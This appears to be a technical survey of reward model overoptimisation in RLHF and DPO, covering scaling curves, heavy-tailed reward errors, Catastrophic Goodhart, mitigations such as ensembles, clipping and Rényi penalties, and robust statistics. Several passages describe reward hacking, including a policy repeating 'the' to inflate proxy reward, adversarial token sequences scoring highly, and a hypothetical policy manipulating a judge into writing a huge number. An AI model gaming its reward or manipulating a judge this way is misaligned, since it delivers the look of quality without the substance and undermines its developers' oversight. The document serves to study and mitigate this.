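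With normal errors, the highest-scoring answer is worth less than its score, but selecting from more answers still helps. The best of a million answers would score 6.9 and be worth 3.4, which is still better than the best of a thousand. Gao and colleagues prove that if values and errors are independent and normal, the expected true value always rises with the score. A fall in true value must therefore have another cause, such as heavy-tailed errors or a reward model that becomes less reliable as the answers become more unusual.

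### Gold and proxy reward models

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how far a policy can be optimised against a reward model before the results get worse. Human labellers would have had to make a huge number of judgements, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of answers, and the gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, always marking the answer it scored higher as the better one. The researchers kept a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

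They then optimised the policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. They measured the distance from the initial policy as d = √KL. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 when n is 1,000.

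In both cases, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score continued to rise. With the initial policy's average score set to zero, these formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are positive constants that depend on the method and the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e² (about 7.4) times the KL divergence at its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

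One of their prompts asks what is full of holes but still holds water. With a small proxy of 12 million parameters, the best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. The best of 100 described a tornado full of sharp debris and scored 0.90 on the proxy but −0.34 on the gold model. Scores on single prompts don't follow the curves closely. The best of 30,000 was an answer about potholes, with a gold score slightly higher than the sponge's.

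Gao and colleagues think that α is smaller than the slope of the proxy score because of selection error, and that β comes mainly from the policy moving beyond the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding extra length well after it has stopped helping.

β fell smoothly as reward models grew, roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of parameters. The gold score therefore peaked later and higher with larger reward models. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons, below which the reward models hardly did better than chance. Training on 2,000 comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, whereas a single pass over 8,000 did much better. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from optimisation than the smaller one because it started out better, but its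 gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Adding a KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping early. At a given KL divergence, the gold score was no higher with the penalty than without it, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so one can't use KL divergence to compare how much different methods have optimised.

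The experiment measures only the difference between the proxy and the gold model. A gold model can differ from what people want, and labellers may choose answers that look good but aren't. In practice, overoptimisation could therefore begin earlier than these curves suggest.

### Later tests of the curves

DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, but its results follow the same curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements to measure how often a policy's answers beat human-written ones. The formula used for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. Correcting for answer length did not reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

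Another way to reduce overoptimisation is to collect new labels as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and a new reward model with the same α and β is trained for every round, the final gold score is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

At the distance where a single round would peak, the formula gives k rounds a score 1 + log k times that of a single round, or 2.4 times for four rounds. It can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds, because the score would grow without limit.

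*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF with a policy of 410 million parameters, proxy reward models of 70 million and 160 million, and a gold reward model of 7 billion. In the first round, the gold score became negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL if the policy restarted from the supervised fine-tuned model each time. Training each reward model on the data from all rounds worked better than using only the newest pairs or a sample of fixed size. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

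The estimate from Gao and colleagues assumes that each round continues from the previous policy. When Wolf and colleagues trained this way, the policy overoptimised in the second round and never recovered, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. But each round was long enough to overoptimise, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from many short rounds. They also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, which moved apart again at high KL in every round, even while the averages got closer from one round to the next.

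### Why DPO can ignore its KL weight

In DPO, β is supposed to keep the policy close to the reference policy. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, showed in 2023 that it can fail to do so when nearly everyone prefers the same answer. Let h measure how far the policy has shifted from answer B towards answer A, compared with the reference policy:

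h = log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B))

If a share p of the labels on this pair favour A, the average DPO loss is

−p · log σ(βh) − (1 − p) · log σ(−βh)

Setting the derivative to zero gives σ(βh) = p, so the best shift is h = (1/β) · log(p/(1 − p)). When all the labels favour A, p is 1 and h is infinite for every positive β. The optimal policy then gives B no probability, even if B was common under the reference policy. A larger β slows the approach to this limit but doesn't change it.

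This can easily happen when the true preference is strong but not unanimous. If 99% of people prefer A to B and ten random people label the pair, all ten will choose A about 90% of the time. A pair with only one label is always unanimous.

Ordinary RLHF is less exposed to this because a reward model that has not fitted every label perfectly gives finite rewards, which the KL penalty can balance. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that DPO loses an important source of regularisation by removing the separate reward model.

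Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues traced the problem to what the objective rewards. Both RLHF and DPO in effect maximise the average of log(q/(1 − q)), minus a KL penalty, where q is the probability that people prefer the policy's answer to an alternative. Raising q from 0.99 to 0.999 earns slightly more than raising it from 0.5 to 0.9, and there is no upper limit. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises q itself, which can't exceed 1. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives the loss for a pair in which A is the preferred answer as

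(βh − 1/2)²

This loss is lowest at h = 1/(2β), and going beyond that point increases it. If only a share p of the labels favour A, the best shift is (2p − 1)/(2β). With β = 0.1, the two methods compare as follows:

| Share of labels favouring A | Best shift h under DPO | Best shift h under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1 |
| 90% | 22 | 4 |
| 100% | Infinite | 5 |

A shift of 22 multiplies the odds of A over B by about 3.5 billion, while a shift of 4 multiplies them by about 55. The same β doesn't mean the same strength of penalty in the two methods, so the main difference is in the last row. In a small simulated experiment by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, DPO overfitted but IPO did not.

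IPO limits the ratio between two answers' probabilities but not the probability of either one. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that many policies can therefore minimise the loss, including some far from the reference policy. With a target of h = 5, the policy could make A a hundred times less likely if B became nearly 15,000 times less likely, and the lost probability would go to answers that nobody has compared.

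Something similar happens in DPO, where training often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected answers. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) gives an example where this happens because DPO wrongly extrapolates rewards to answers outside the dataset. A large β can prevent this, but then the policy learns less from the preferences. The paper proposes adding a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the probability ratio π/π₀ instead of its logarithm. For an answer that has become 10,000 times as likely, the ratio is 10,000 but its logarithm is only 9.2, so the new penalty restrains large increases much more strongly and works with a smaller β.

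### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

An ensemble is a set of reward models whose scores are combined. If the models' errors are independent, averaging their scores reduces selection error. In the example with 1,000 answers, averaging three models cuts the error variance from 1 to 1/3 and raises the winner's expected value from 2.3 to 2.8. But if half of each model's error variance comes from a shared mistake, such as overrating long answers, averaging three models raises the winner's expected value only to 2.5, and adding more models cannot raise it above about 2.65.

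*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) also tested more cautious ways of combining the models' scores than averaging them. Worst-case optimisation uses the lowest score in the ensemble, and uncertainty-weighted optimisation subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the average. Suppose three models give one answer scores of 5, 5 and 5, and another 9, 6 and 3. The second answer has the higher average, 6, but its lowest score is 3, so worst-case optimisation favours the first. Neither method can detect a mistake that all the models share. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2024 that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, because policies still exploited errors the models had in common.

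Wolf and colleagues combined the reward models from successive rounds and found that averaging them was no better than using the latest one. Worst-case optimisation improved considerably with the larger proxies. By the fourth round, its results were close to those from training one model on all the data.

Uncertainty penalties can also work with a single reward model, by lowering the scores of answers the model has little information about. Zhu and colleagues tried this in their simulated problem with rarely compared answers and still saw overfitting. They explain that the method's theoretical guarantee requires a limit on the size of the rewards. A score that can grow without limit will eventually outweigh any fixed penalty.

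Batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, which Hong and colleagues proposed in 2025, is meant to limit extreme rewards during training. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't depend on the absolute level of the scores, so all the scores in a batch can drift up or down together. The method adds a penalty when they don't sum to zero. This discourages an unusually high score unless others offset it, but the penalty alone doesn't limit the gap within a pair, since scores of +10 and −10 also sum to zero.

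### Advantage sign robustness

Researchers call the weight that GRPO gives an answer its advantage. The sign of the advantage determines whether training makes the answer more or less likely, so an error matters most when it turns a minus into a plus. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measure how easily this could happen for each answer. Their method, SignCert-PO, uses the fact that a reward model's last layer computes a weighted sum of the answer's internal features. The smallest change in those weights that could flip the sign of advantage A is

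Δ = |A| / ‖features of the answer − average features of its group‖

An answer with unusual features and only a small advantage has a low Δ. The method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets how much error to allow for. Suppose two answers each have an advantage of 0.5, and their features are at distances of 1 and 5 from the group average, so their Δ values are 0.5 and 0.1. With ε = 0.2, the first advantage shrinks to 0.3, while the second becomes −0.5, so training makes the second answer less likely instead of more likely.

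Ono and colleagues compared the method with several others on summarising posts and following instructions. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which a gold model preferred the policy's answer to a human-written one. Pythia and Qwen are families of open language models, whose sizes are given in billions of parameters.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Qwen 3B | Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen 3B |
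|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Standard method (a GRPO variant) | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| Uncertainty-weighted ensemble | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| Regularised reward model (BSPO) | 40.4 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
| Single-model uncertainty penalty (AdvPO) | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
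| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

Whether optimisation with the standard method helped depended on the task. On the instruction tasks it made the policy worse than supervised fine-tuning, but on most of the summary tasks it made the policy much better. The ensemble did worse than the standard method on all four summary tasks and better on both instruction tasks. It may have been at a disadvantage because its three members were smaller than the single reward model, to keep the total size comparable. SignCert-PO came first in five of the six columns, but its lead was small in some of them, and several of the competing results come from a single run. The researchers also chose every method's settings by its gold win rate, which would cost developers more if the gold standard were human judgement.

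SignCert-PO still needs a KL penalty. At a very low KL weight of 0.001, the gold score collapsed with both SignCert-PO and the standard method. At weights of 0.005 and 0.01, SignCert-PO did better than the standard method. Its final gold score was also higher than the standard method's peak, so stopping the standard method at its best point would not have matched it.

The benefit was largest with the smallest preference dataset, which had about 116,000 pairs, one for each prompt. When Ono and colleagues generated up to 20 pairs per prompt, the difference between the methods narrowed. Beyond a million pairs, the reward model began to overfit and both methods did worse. The cause may be the same as in InstructGPT, since the extra pairs reused the same prompts.

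## Why do rare, very large reward errors matter most?

When a reward model's errors are normally distributed and independent of true value, picking answers with higher scores always helps at least a little. That can stop being true if a few of the errors are enormous. To see why, write the proxy reward of an answer as

U = V + X

where V is its true utility and X is the reward model's error. Optimisation raises U, and it can do so through V, through X or through both. The result depends largely on how often V and X take extreme values when the reference policy writes the answers.

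### Light and heavy tails

The tail of X is the probability P(X > x) for large x. A distribution is heavy-tailed if this probability falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning e^(sx) · P(X > x) grows without limit for every positive s. Otherwise it is light-tailed.

The normal distribution is light-tailed. A standard normal variable exceeds 5 about once in 3.5 million draws, and 10 about once in 10²³. A power law such as P(X > x) = 1/x³ (for x above 1) is heavy-tailed. X exceeds 5 once in 125 draws and 10 once in 1,000, and doubling x always divides the probability by eight.

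In best-of-n sampling with normal tails, the top score grows only like √(2 log n), as *Whether or Where?* (2026) derives, so each further unit takes many more samples than the last. Going from 1,000 standard normal draws to a million raises the average maximum only from 3.2 to 4.9. Under the power law, the same increase raises the typical maximum from around 10 to around 100.

When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed variables is very large, usually one of them accounts for nearly all of it. The proxy reward is the sum of utility and error, so if the error has a much heavier tail than the utility, an extreme proxy reward probably comes mostly from the error.

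### Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that the KL penalty can fail completely when the errors are heavy-tailed. Some policies then achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while their KL divergence from the reference policy is arbitrarily close to zero. If true utility is light-tailed, these policies are hardly more useful than the reference policy.

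For example, suppose the reference policy produces a certain output with probability 0.0001. The reward model mistakenly gives this output 1,000,000 and gives every other output 0. Now raise its probability to 0.001 and scale the others down to make room. The KL divergence is

0.001 · log(0.001/0.0001) + 0.999 · log(0.999/0.9999) ≈ 0.0014 nats

A nat is the unit of KL divergence when it is calculated with natural logarithms. The average reward rises by 0.0009 × 1,000,000 = 900, while the penalty for this change, with β = 0.1, is 0.00014. Someone reading samples would see almost no difference, since 999 answers in 1,000 still come from the same distribution as before.

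The proof applies the same trick to all the answers with a reward above some threshold t. It multiplies their probabilities by a common factor, chosen so that they add up to c/t. Each of these answers has a reward of more than t, so together they add about c or more to the average. The cost is

KL ≤ (c/t) · log( (c/t) / P(U > t) )

Here is what happens with the power law above and c = 100:

| Threshold t | Probability above t, before | Probability above t, after | KL divergence, at most |
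|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁻¹² | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.0001 | 0.0032 |
| 10⁸ | 10⁻²⁴ | 0.000001 | 0.00004 |

The average reward goes up by about 100 or more in every row, while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. Since c can be any number, the gain has no limit. The divergence shrinks because, with a heavy tail, −log P(U > t) grows more slowly than t. With an exponential tail, P(U > t) = e^(−t), the divergence settles at c, so each extra unit of reward adds about one nat. With a normal tail, the divergence rises with t.

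A light-tailed utility can't rise much at such a low KL divergence. If V is standard normal under the reference policy, a policy at divergence d can raise V's average by at most √(2d). At 0.0014 nats, that is about 0.05 standard deviations.

The theorem shows that these policies exist but not that training will find them. With an ordinary KL penalty, Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence both keep growing, and true utility might grow too. They are more worried about setups that adjust the penalty to hold the KL divergence at a target. Suppose a policy can change the quality of its normal answers, how often it exploits errors, and how large those errors are. Once exploited errors supply most of the average reward, the policy gains more by giving up quality to reach larger errors than by exploiting errors less often.

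Researchers produced the effect in a training run on Pythia 1B with a KL target of 0.5. A reward model stood in for true utility, and to get the proxy reward they added a heavy-tailed error that depended on how many times the word "the" appeared. Midway through training, the text was still reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later the model wrote "the" over and over, and the proxy reward passed a billion. The run shows that training can find such a policy, although the researchers designed the error to be easy to exploit.

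A reader of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum version of the paper, reasonably objected that the policy would normally have to produce some of these answers during training to learn them, and that rewards large enough to change the policy should be easy to spot as outliers. The reply was that this was fair, but that future training methods might not let people inspect the rewards.

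### When light tails are enough

Weakening the penalty (lowering β) raises true utility V when the errors X are light-tailed and independent of V. The best policy weights each answer by exp(U/β) = exp(V/β) · exp(X/β), and because X is independent of V, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of V. At a given β, true utility is therefore as high as it would be with a perfect reward model. If V and X are both standard normal, average utility is 1/β, so it rises from 1 to 10 as β falls from 1 to 0.1. In this example, the KL divergence is twice what it would be without the errors.

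Kwa and colleagues state the general result for any light-tailed V and X, provided V has no upper limit, but it strictly requires tails that fall faster than every exponential. With an exponential tail, the average of exp(U/β) is infinite once β is small enough, so no best policy exists. With a heavy tail, this happens at every β.

They also simulated best-of-n sampling for n up to 65,536. The utility had a standard deviation of 2, and most of the error distributions had a standard deviation of 1, so the errors were usually the smaller part of the score. With normally distributed errors, the winner's utility kept rising as n grew. With log-normal or Student t errors, which are heavy-tailed, it rose and then began to fall, in most cases once n reached a few hundred or a thousand. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its variance is infinite, selection never raised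 the winner's utility. A developer who knew only the typical size of the errors could not have predicted these differences.

### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts generated by a Llama 2 chat model. The Pythia scores on random tokens and the Starling scores on generated text both looked normally distributed. Starling's scores on random tokens had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, and the researchers judged that case ambiguous. They gave more weight to the generated text because a chat model is a more realistic reference policy than random tokens.

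Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so the paper also used an adversarial search to find token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary output, and its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. A policy that used it for 1% of its answers would gain about 0.019 in average reward, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model. At the same divergence, a policy could draw every answer from the highest-scoring 1.6 millionths of ordinary outputs. The search therefore did not find the enormous gains at small divergence that the theorem describes.

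The measurements can't rule out rarer errors. An output that appears once in a million samples has a 1.6% chance of turning up among 16,000, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences. The errors could also be heavy-tailed even when the scores are light-tailed, because extreme values of V and X could cancel, though the researchers consider this unlikely. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) points out that the researchers didn't fit a generalised Pareto distribution, the standard model for values above a high threshold, or test whether the estimated parameters were stable.

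More recent work found something similar for ordinary text. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that common open reward models often appear roughly light-tailed on prompts like those in their training data. But when they trained a policy to exploit an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model with unusual token sequences, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. This doesn't show that the rewards were heavy-tailed, since an exponential tail is also heavier than a normal one but doesn't count as heavy. The attack was also artificial, because the reward model saw the response tokens without the prompt. Still, the result suggests that reward tails measured before training may not describe the rewards of the answers a policy finds during training.

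*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimated the tail of the reward distribution separately for 500 prompts and found large differences between prompts. But it scaled rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and used "heavy tail" to mean that many answers score close to the maximum, so its estimates don't show whether any reward model makes very large errors.

Open-ended tasks may be more dangerous than chat. The forum version of the paper gives the example of agents that exploit bugs in a physics simulator to reach values thousands of times larger than normal. In another example, a judge rates answers on an unlimited scale, and a policy might manipulate the judge into writing a huge number.

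### Weak, strong and benign Goodhart's law

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies what happens without a KL penalty, when one keeps only the options with the highest proxy scores and makes the cutoff increasingly strict. It tracks the correlation between proxy and true utility among the options that remain. The paper calls Goodhart's law weak if this correlation falls to about zero, so that further selection is useless, and strong if the correlation becomes negative, so that further selection does harm.

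Suppose true utility is spread evenly between 0 and 1, independently of the error. If the error is exponential with a mean of 0.1, the expected utility of the selected options rises to 0.90 as selection gets stronger, and stays there. If the error follows a power law, expected utility first rises and then falls back towards 0.5, the average without selection.

Among options that score above a high threshold, better options tend to have lower proxy scores. Suppose the proxy score is utility plus an error that follows a power law, with density falling like 1/x⁵, and we keep only the options that score above 3. Those with a utility of 0 have an expected score of 4, while those with a utility of 1 have an expected score of 3.67. A worse option needs a larger error to pass the threshold, and under a power law, the larger the required error, the further the actual error is likely to exceed it.

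For power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how selective one can safely be. Under this limit, keeping less than the top 14% is unsafe even when proxy and utility have an overall correlation of 0.99, and keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The limit is much less strict if utility also follows a power law. In one such example, selection became harmful only at around the top one in four million. If the error's tail is thinner than the utility's, selection makes the proxy more reliable.

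These results mostly assume that errors are independent of utility. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption and redefines the terms by what happens to expected utility.

| Term | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Not used | Correlation falls to zero, but expected utility still rises to its maximum |
| Weak | Correlation falls to about zero | Expected utility stays below its maximum |
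| Strong | Correlation becomes negative | Expected utility falls to its minimum |

The example with power-law errors is therefore strong by the 2024 definition but weak by the 2025 definition, because expected utility ends at 0.5 rather than 0. Catastrophic Goodhart is also weak by the 2025 definition, because utility returns to the reference policy's level.

For normal utility and error with variances a and b and covariance c, Majka and El-Mhamdi find that when the proxy exceeds a high threshold m, expected utility is about

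m · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

If a is larger than b, utility always rises with m whatever the covariance, so the effect is benign. If a is smaller than b, utility can fall as the proxy rises, even though both tails are light. For example, with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the formula gives −0.25m.

The second case combines an exponential utility with a power-law error, constructed so that the largest errors fall on the least useful options. Expected utility drops toward zero as the proxy score rises, and it drops faster when the error's tail is lighter. If the error's density falls like 1/x³ and its smallest value is 1, expected utility at a proxy score of 10 is about 0.01. With 1/x⁵ it is about 0.0001. This reverses the usual pattern because an error of 10 is more extreme under the lighter tail, and the construction pairs more extreme errors with lower utility. Few real reward models are likely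 to behave this way, but the example shows that the weight of the tail does not determine the outcome by itself.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang give an example with an even worse outcome. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of utility, but its tail is heaviest for the worst options. As selection becomes stricter, the expected utility of the selected options falls without limit.

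Dependence may also explain why optimising against apparently light-tailed reward models can still make answers worse, as in the overoptimisation curves. Kwa and colleagues think this is the most likely explanation, though they can't rule out undetected heavy tails. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) reports a pattern of this sort in real reward scores, where correct answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers often have a larger variance.

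Suppose correct answers have normally distributed scores with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and an equal number of wrong answers have normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Above a score of 1, correct answers outnumber wrong ones by about 1.6 to 1. Above a score of 5, wrong answers outnumber correct ones by nearly 200 to 1. Best-of-n would therefore pick mostly wrong answers at large n, even though neither distribution has heavy tails.

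### Bounded and clipped rewards

The obvious remedy for enormous errors is to limit the reward by clipping, which replaces any value outside a chosen range with the nearest end of the range. In the example with the mistaken reward of 1,000,000, clipping at 10 would cut the gain from 900 to 0.009. If all rewards lie between 0 and B, a policy at KL divergence d can raise its average reward by at most B · √(d/2), so the largest possible gain approaches zero as d does. Kwa and colleagues say that clipping would have prevented the result in their run with "the".

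The limit must apply to each answer's reward. If developers instead apply a bounded function to the average reward, the policy can still reach a high average through rare, enormous reward errors, and training strongly favors this because such errors add very little KL divergence.

The clipped range also has to be small relative to β, because the best policy depends exponentially on the reward divided by β. With rewards between 0 and 10 and β = 0.1, the odds between two answers can still change by a factor of up to e^100, enough for a wrong answer at the top of the range to get almost all of the probability. Clipping also gives all answers above the limit the same reward, so training no longer favors the better ones.

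For a reward model trained on comparisons, that loss is probably small. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 10 means that people prefer the better answer 99.995% of the time, with about one dissenting label expected in 22,000 comparisons. Ordinary preference data can therefore hardly distinguish a gap of 10 from a gap of 20.

Clipping can do serious harm when the extreme values are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent rewarded for its profits. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and clipping removes the agent's incentive to take huge gains and losses fully into account. The strategies below show what could happen if daily rewards are clipped to between −10 and 10.

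| Strategy | Average profit per day | Average clipped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Earn 1 every day | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Earn 2 on 99.9% of days and lose 5,000 on the others | −3.0 | 1.99 |
| Lose 1 on 99% of days and earn 1,000 on the others | 9.0 | −0.89 |

Clipping exactly reverses the ranking of the strategies, so the agent would choose the one that eventually ruins its owner and reject the most profitable one. Clipping only the gains would make the ruinous strategy unattractive, but the agent would still reject the most profitable one. Developers therefore need to know whether extreme rewards are mostly errors before they clip them, and they can't tell from the size of a reward alone.

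### Penalising large changes in probability

Another approach leaves the rewards unchanged and penalizes the policy more heavily for making rare answers much more likely. The forum version of the paper suggests capping how many times more likely any action can become. If whole answers could become at most ten times as likely as under the reference policy, and rewards were never negative, the average reward could be at most ten times the reference policy's average.

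Zhang, Li and colleagues use the Rényi divergence, which for an order α above 1 is

D = (1/(α − 1)) · log( average of (π/π₀)^α under π₀ )

As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence of order α becomes the KL divergence. Higher orders give more weight to large probability ratios. Raising an output's probability from 0.0001 to 0.001 produces a KL divergence of 0.0014 nats, compared with 0.0081 at order 2 and about 1.5 at order 10. For the policy with t = 10⁶ in the earlier table, the KL divergence is at most 0.0032 nats, but the order-2 divergence is about 23.

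They tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against a small reward model, with a stronger reward model standing in for true utility. To create heavy tails, they raised the size of each reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign, which leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. With the KL penalty, the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the score generally rose and levelled off. The attack on the Skywork model showed a similar contrast between the two kinds of penalty.

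Such penalties might suit the trading agent better than clipping, because the agent still receives the full reward for a large gain. But they also discourage it from pursuing rare gains that are real. The experiments don't show how much of the benefit comes from the type of penalty, because the researchers used the same weight, β = 1, throughout. A Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence between the same two policies, so a KL penalty with a larger β might also have prevented some of the collapse.

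## How do classical robust methods limit the effect of outliers?

Suppose nine people rate an answer 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6 and 6, and someone mistypes one of the 5s as 95. The mean rises from 5 to 15, more than twice the highest genuine rating. The median stays at 5. A trimmed mean, which drops a fixed number of values at each end before averaging, rises from 5 to about 5.14 if it drops one at each end. It rises slightly because it now drops the 95 and keeps a 6 that it would otherwise have dropped.

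Deleting outliers before taking the mean is difficult because outliers can distort the statistics used to find them. A common rule flags any value more than three standard deviations from the mean, but the 95 raises the standard deviation to 30. This puts the 95 only 2.67 standard deviations from the mean, so the rule keeps it. No value in a set of nine can be further away than that. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, warns that outliers can be difficult to recognise without a fairly robust estimate to start from, and that several outliers can mask one another.

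A more robust measure of spread is the median distance from the median, which is 1 here. Multiplying it by 1.48 makes it match the standard deviation when the data are normally distributed. The 95 is about 60 of these scaled units from the median.

### Huber's contamination model

To compare methods, one needs a description of what can go wrong. In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber proposed that the data come from a mixture of two distributions:

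F = (1 − ε)P + εQ

P is the distribution one wants to learn about, and the model assumes that it has a known form, such as a normal distribution with an unknown centre. The model also assumes that each data point independently has probability ε, the contamination fraction, of coming from another distribution, Q. Q can be any distribution, so the bad points could be scattered widely, sit together in one place or look just like good ones.

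If P has mean 0, the mean of the mixture is ε times the mean of Q, which can be any number, but the median can move only a limited distance. It moves furthest when all the bad points are on one side. If P is standard normal, the median then moves to the point b where (1 − ε)Φ(b) = 1/2, and Φ(b) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below b. With ε = 0.1, b is 0.14. In the earlier example, where one thermometer in ten reads 20 degrees too high, the mean is 2 degrees too high. If correct readings have a standard deviation of 5 degrees, the median is only about 0.7 degrees too high.

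With 10% contamination, the median's bias exceeds its random error once there are more than about a hundred readings. Loh also shows that no other method can do better in the worst case, provided that adding a constant to every reading adds the same constant to the method's estimate.

Huber's model doesn't cover an adversary who looks at the good data before deciding which points to alter. In a stricter model, someone draws n points from P and an adversary then replaces any εn of them. For normal data with variance 1, Loh gives a lower limit on the error of any method, proportional to

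ε + √(log(1/δ)/n)

where δ is the acceptable probability of a larger error. The median achieves this limit up to a constant factor, so even an informed adversary can't do much more damage to it than random contamination can.

### The influence function

Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, studied how an estimate responds to a very small amount of contamination. Let T(F) be the value an estimator gives for the distribution F. Mix in a small share t of data at the point x, and the influence function is the rate at which the estimate changes:

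IF(x) = limit, as t → 0, of [ T((1 − t)F + t·(all weight at x)) − T(F) ] / t

For the mean, the new estimate is (1 − t)μ + tx, where μ is the old one. The change is t(x − μ), so the influence is x − μ and has no upper limit. For the median m, the influence is

sign(x − m) / (2f(m))

where f(m) is the density of the data at the median. For a standard normal distribution this is +1.25 for any point above the median and −1.25 for any point below it. If 1% of the data sit at 10, the mean moves by 0.1 and the median by about 0.0125. If they sit at 1,000 instead, the mean moves by 10 and the median by the same 0.0125.

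In large samples, an estimator's variance is approximately its average squared influence divided by the sample size. For standard normal data, the average squared influence is 1 for the mean and 1.253², or 1.57, for the median. The median therefore needs about 157 clean readings to be as precise as the mean of 100, which gives it an efficiency of 64% relative to the mean.

Multiplying ε by the largest possible influence gives an approximate worst-case bias. For the median at ε = 0.1, the approximation is 0.125, close to the true 0.14. At 0.25 it gives 0.31 instead of 0.43, and at 0.4 it gives 0.50 instead of 0.97. The influence function describes the effect of small amounts of contamination, so large amounts require another measure.

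### The breakdown point

The breakdown point is the smallest share of bad data that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. *The Breakdown Point*, by Davies and Gather, traces the idea to Hampel's work of 1968, and a simpler version for finite samples to Donoho and Huber in the early 1980s. *Breakdown and Groups* defines the finite-sample version as the smallest number of points someone must change to make the estimate arbitrarily extreme, divided by the sample size n.

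For nine ratings, the breakdown point is 1/9 for the mean and 5/9 for the median. The mean's breakdown point approaches zero as the sample grows. If someone changes four of the nine ratings, five genuine ones remain, and the median can't lie outside their range. Loh instead uses the largest fraction of ratings that can be changed while the estimate stays bounded, which is 0 for the mean and 4/9 for the median. Under both definitions, the median's breakdown point approaches one half in large samples. A trimmed mean that drops 10% at each end has a breakdown point of 10%.

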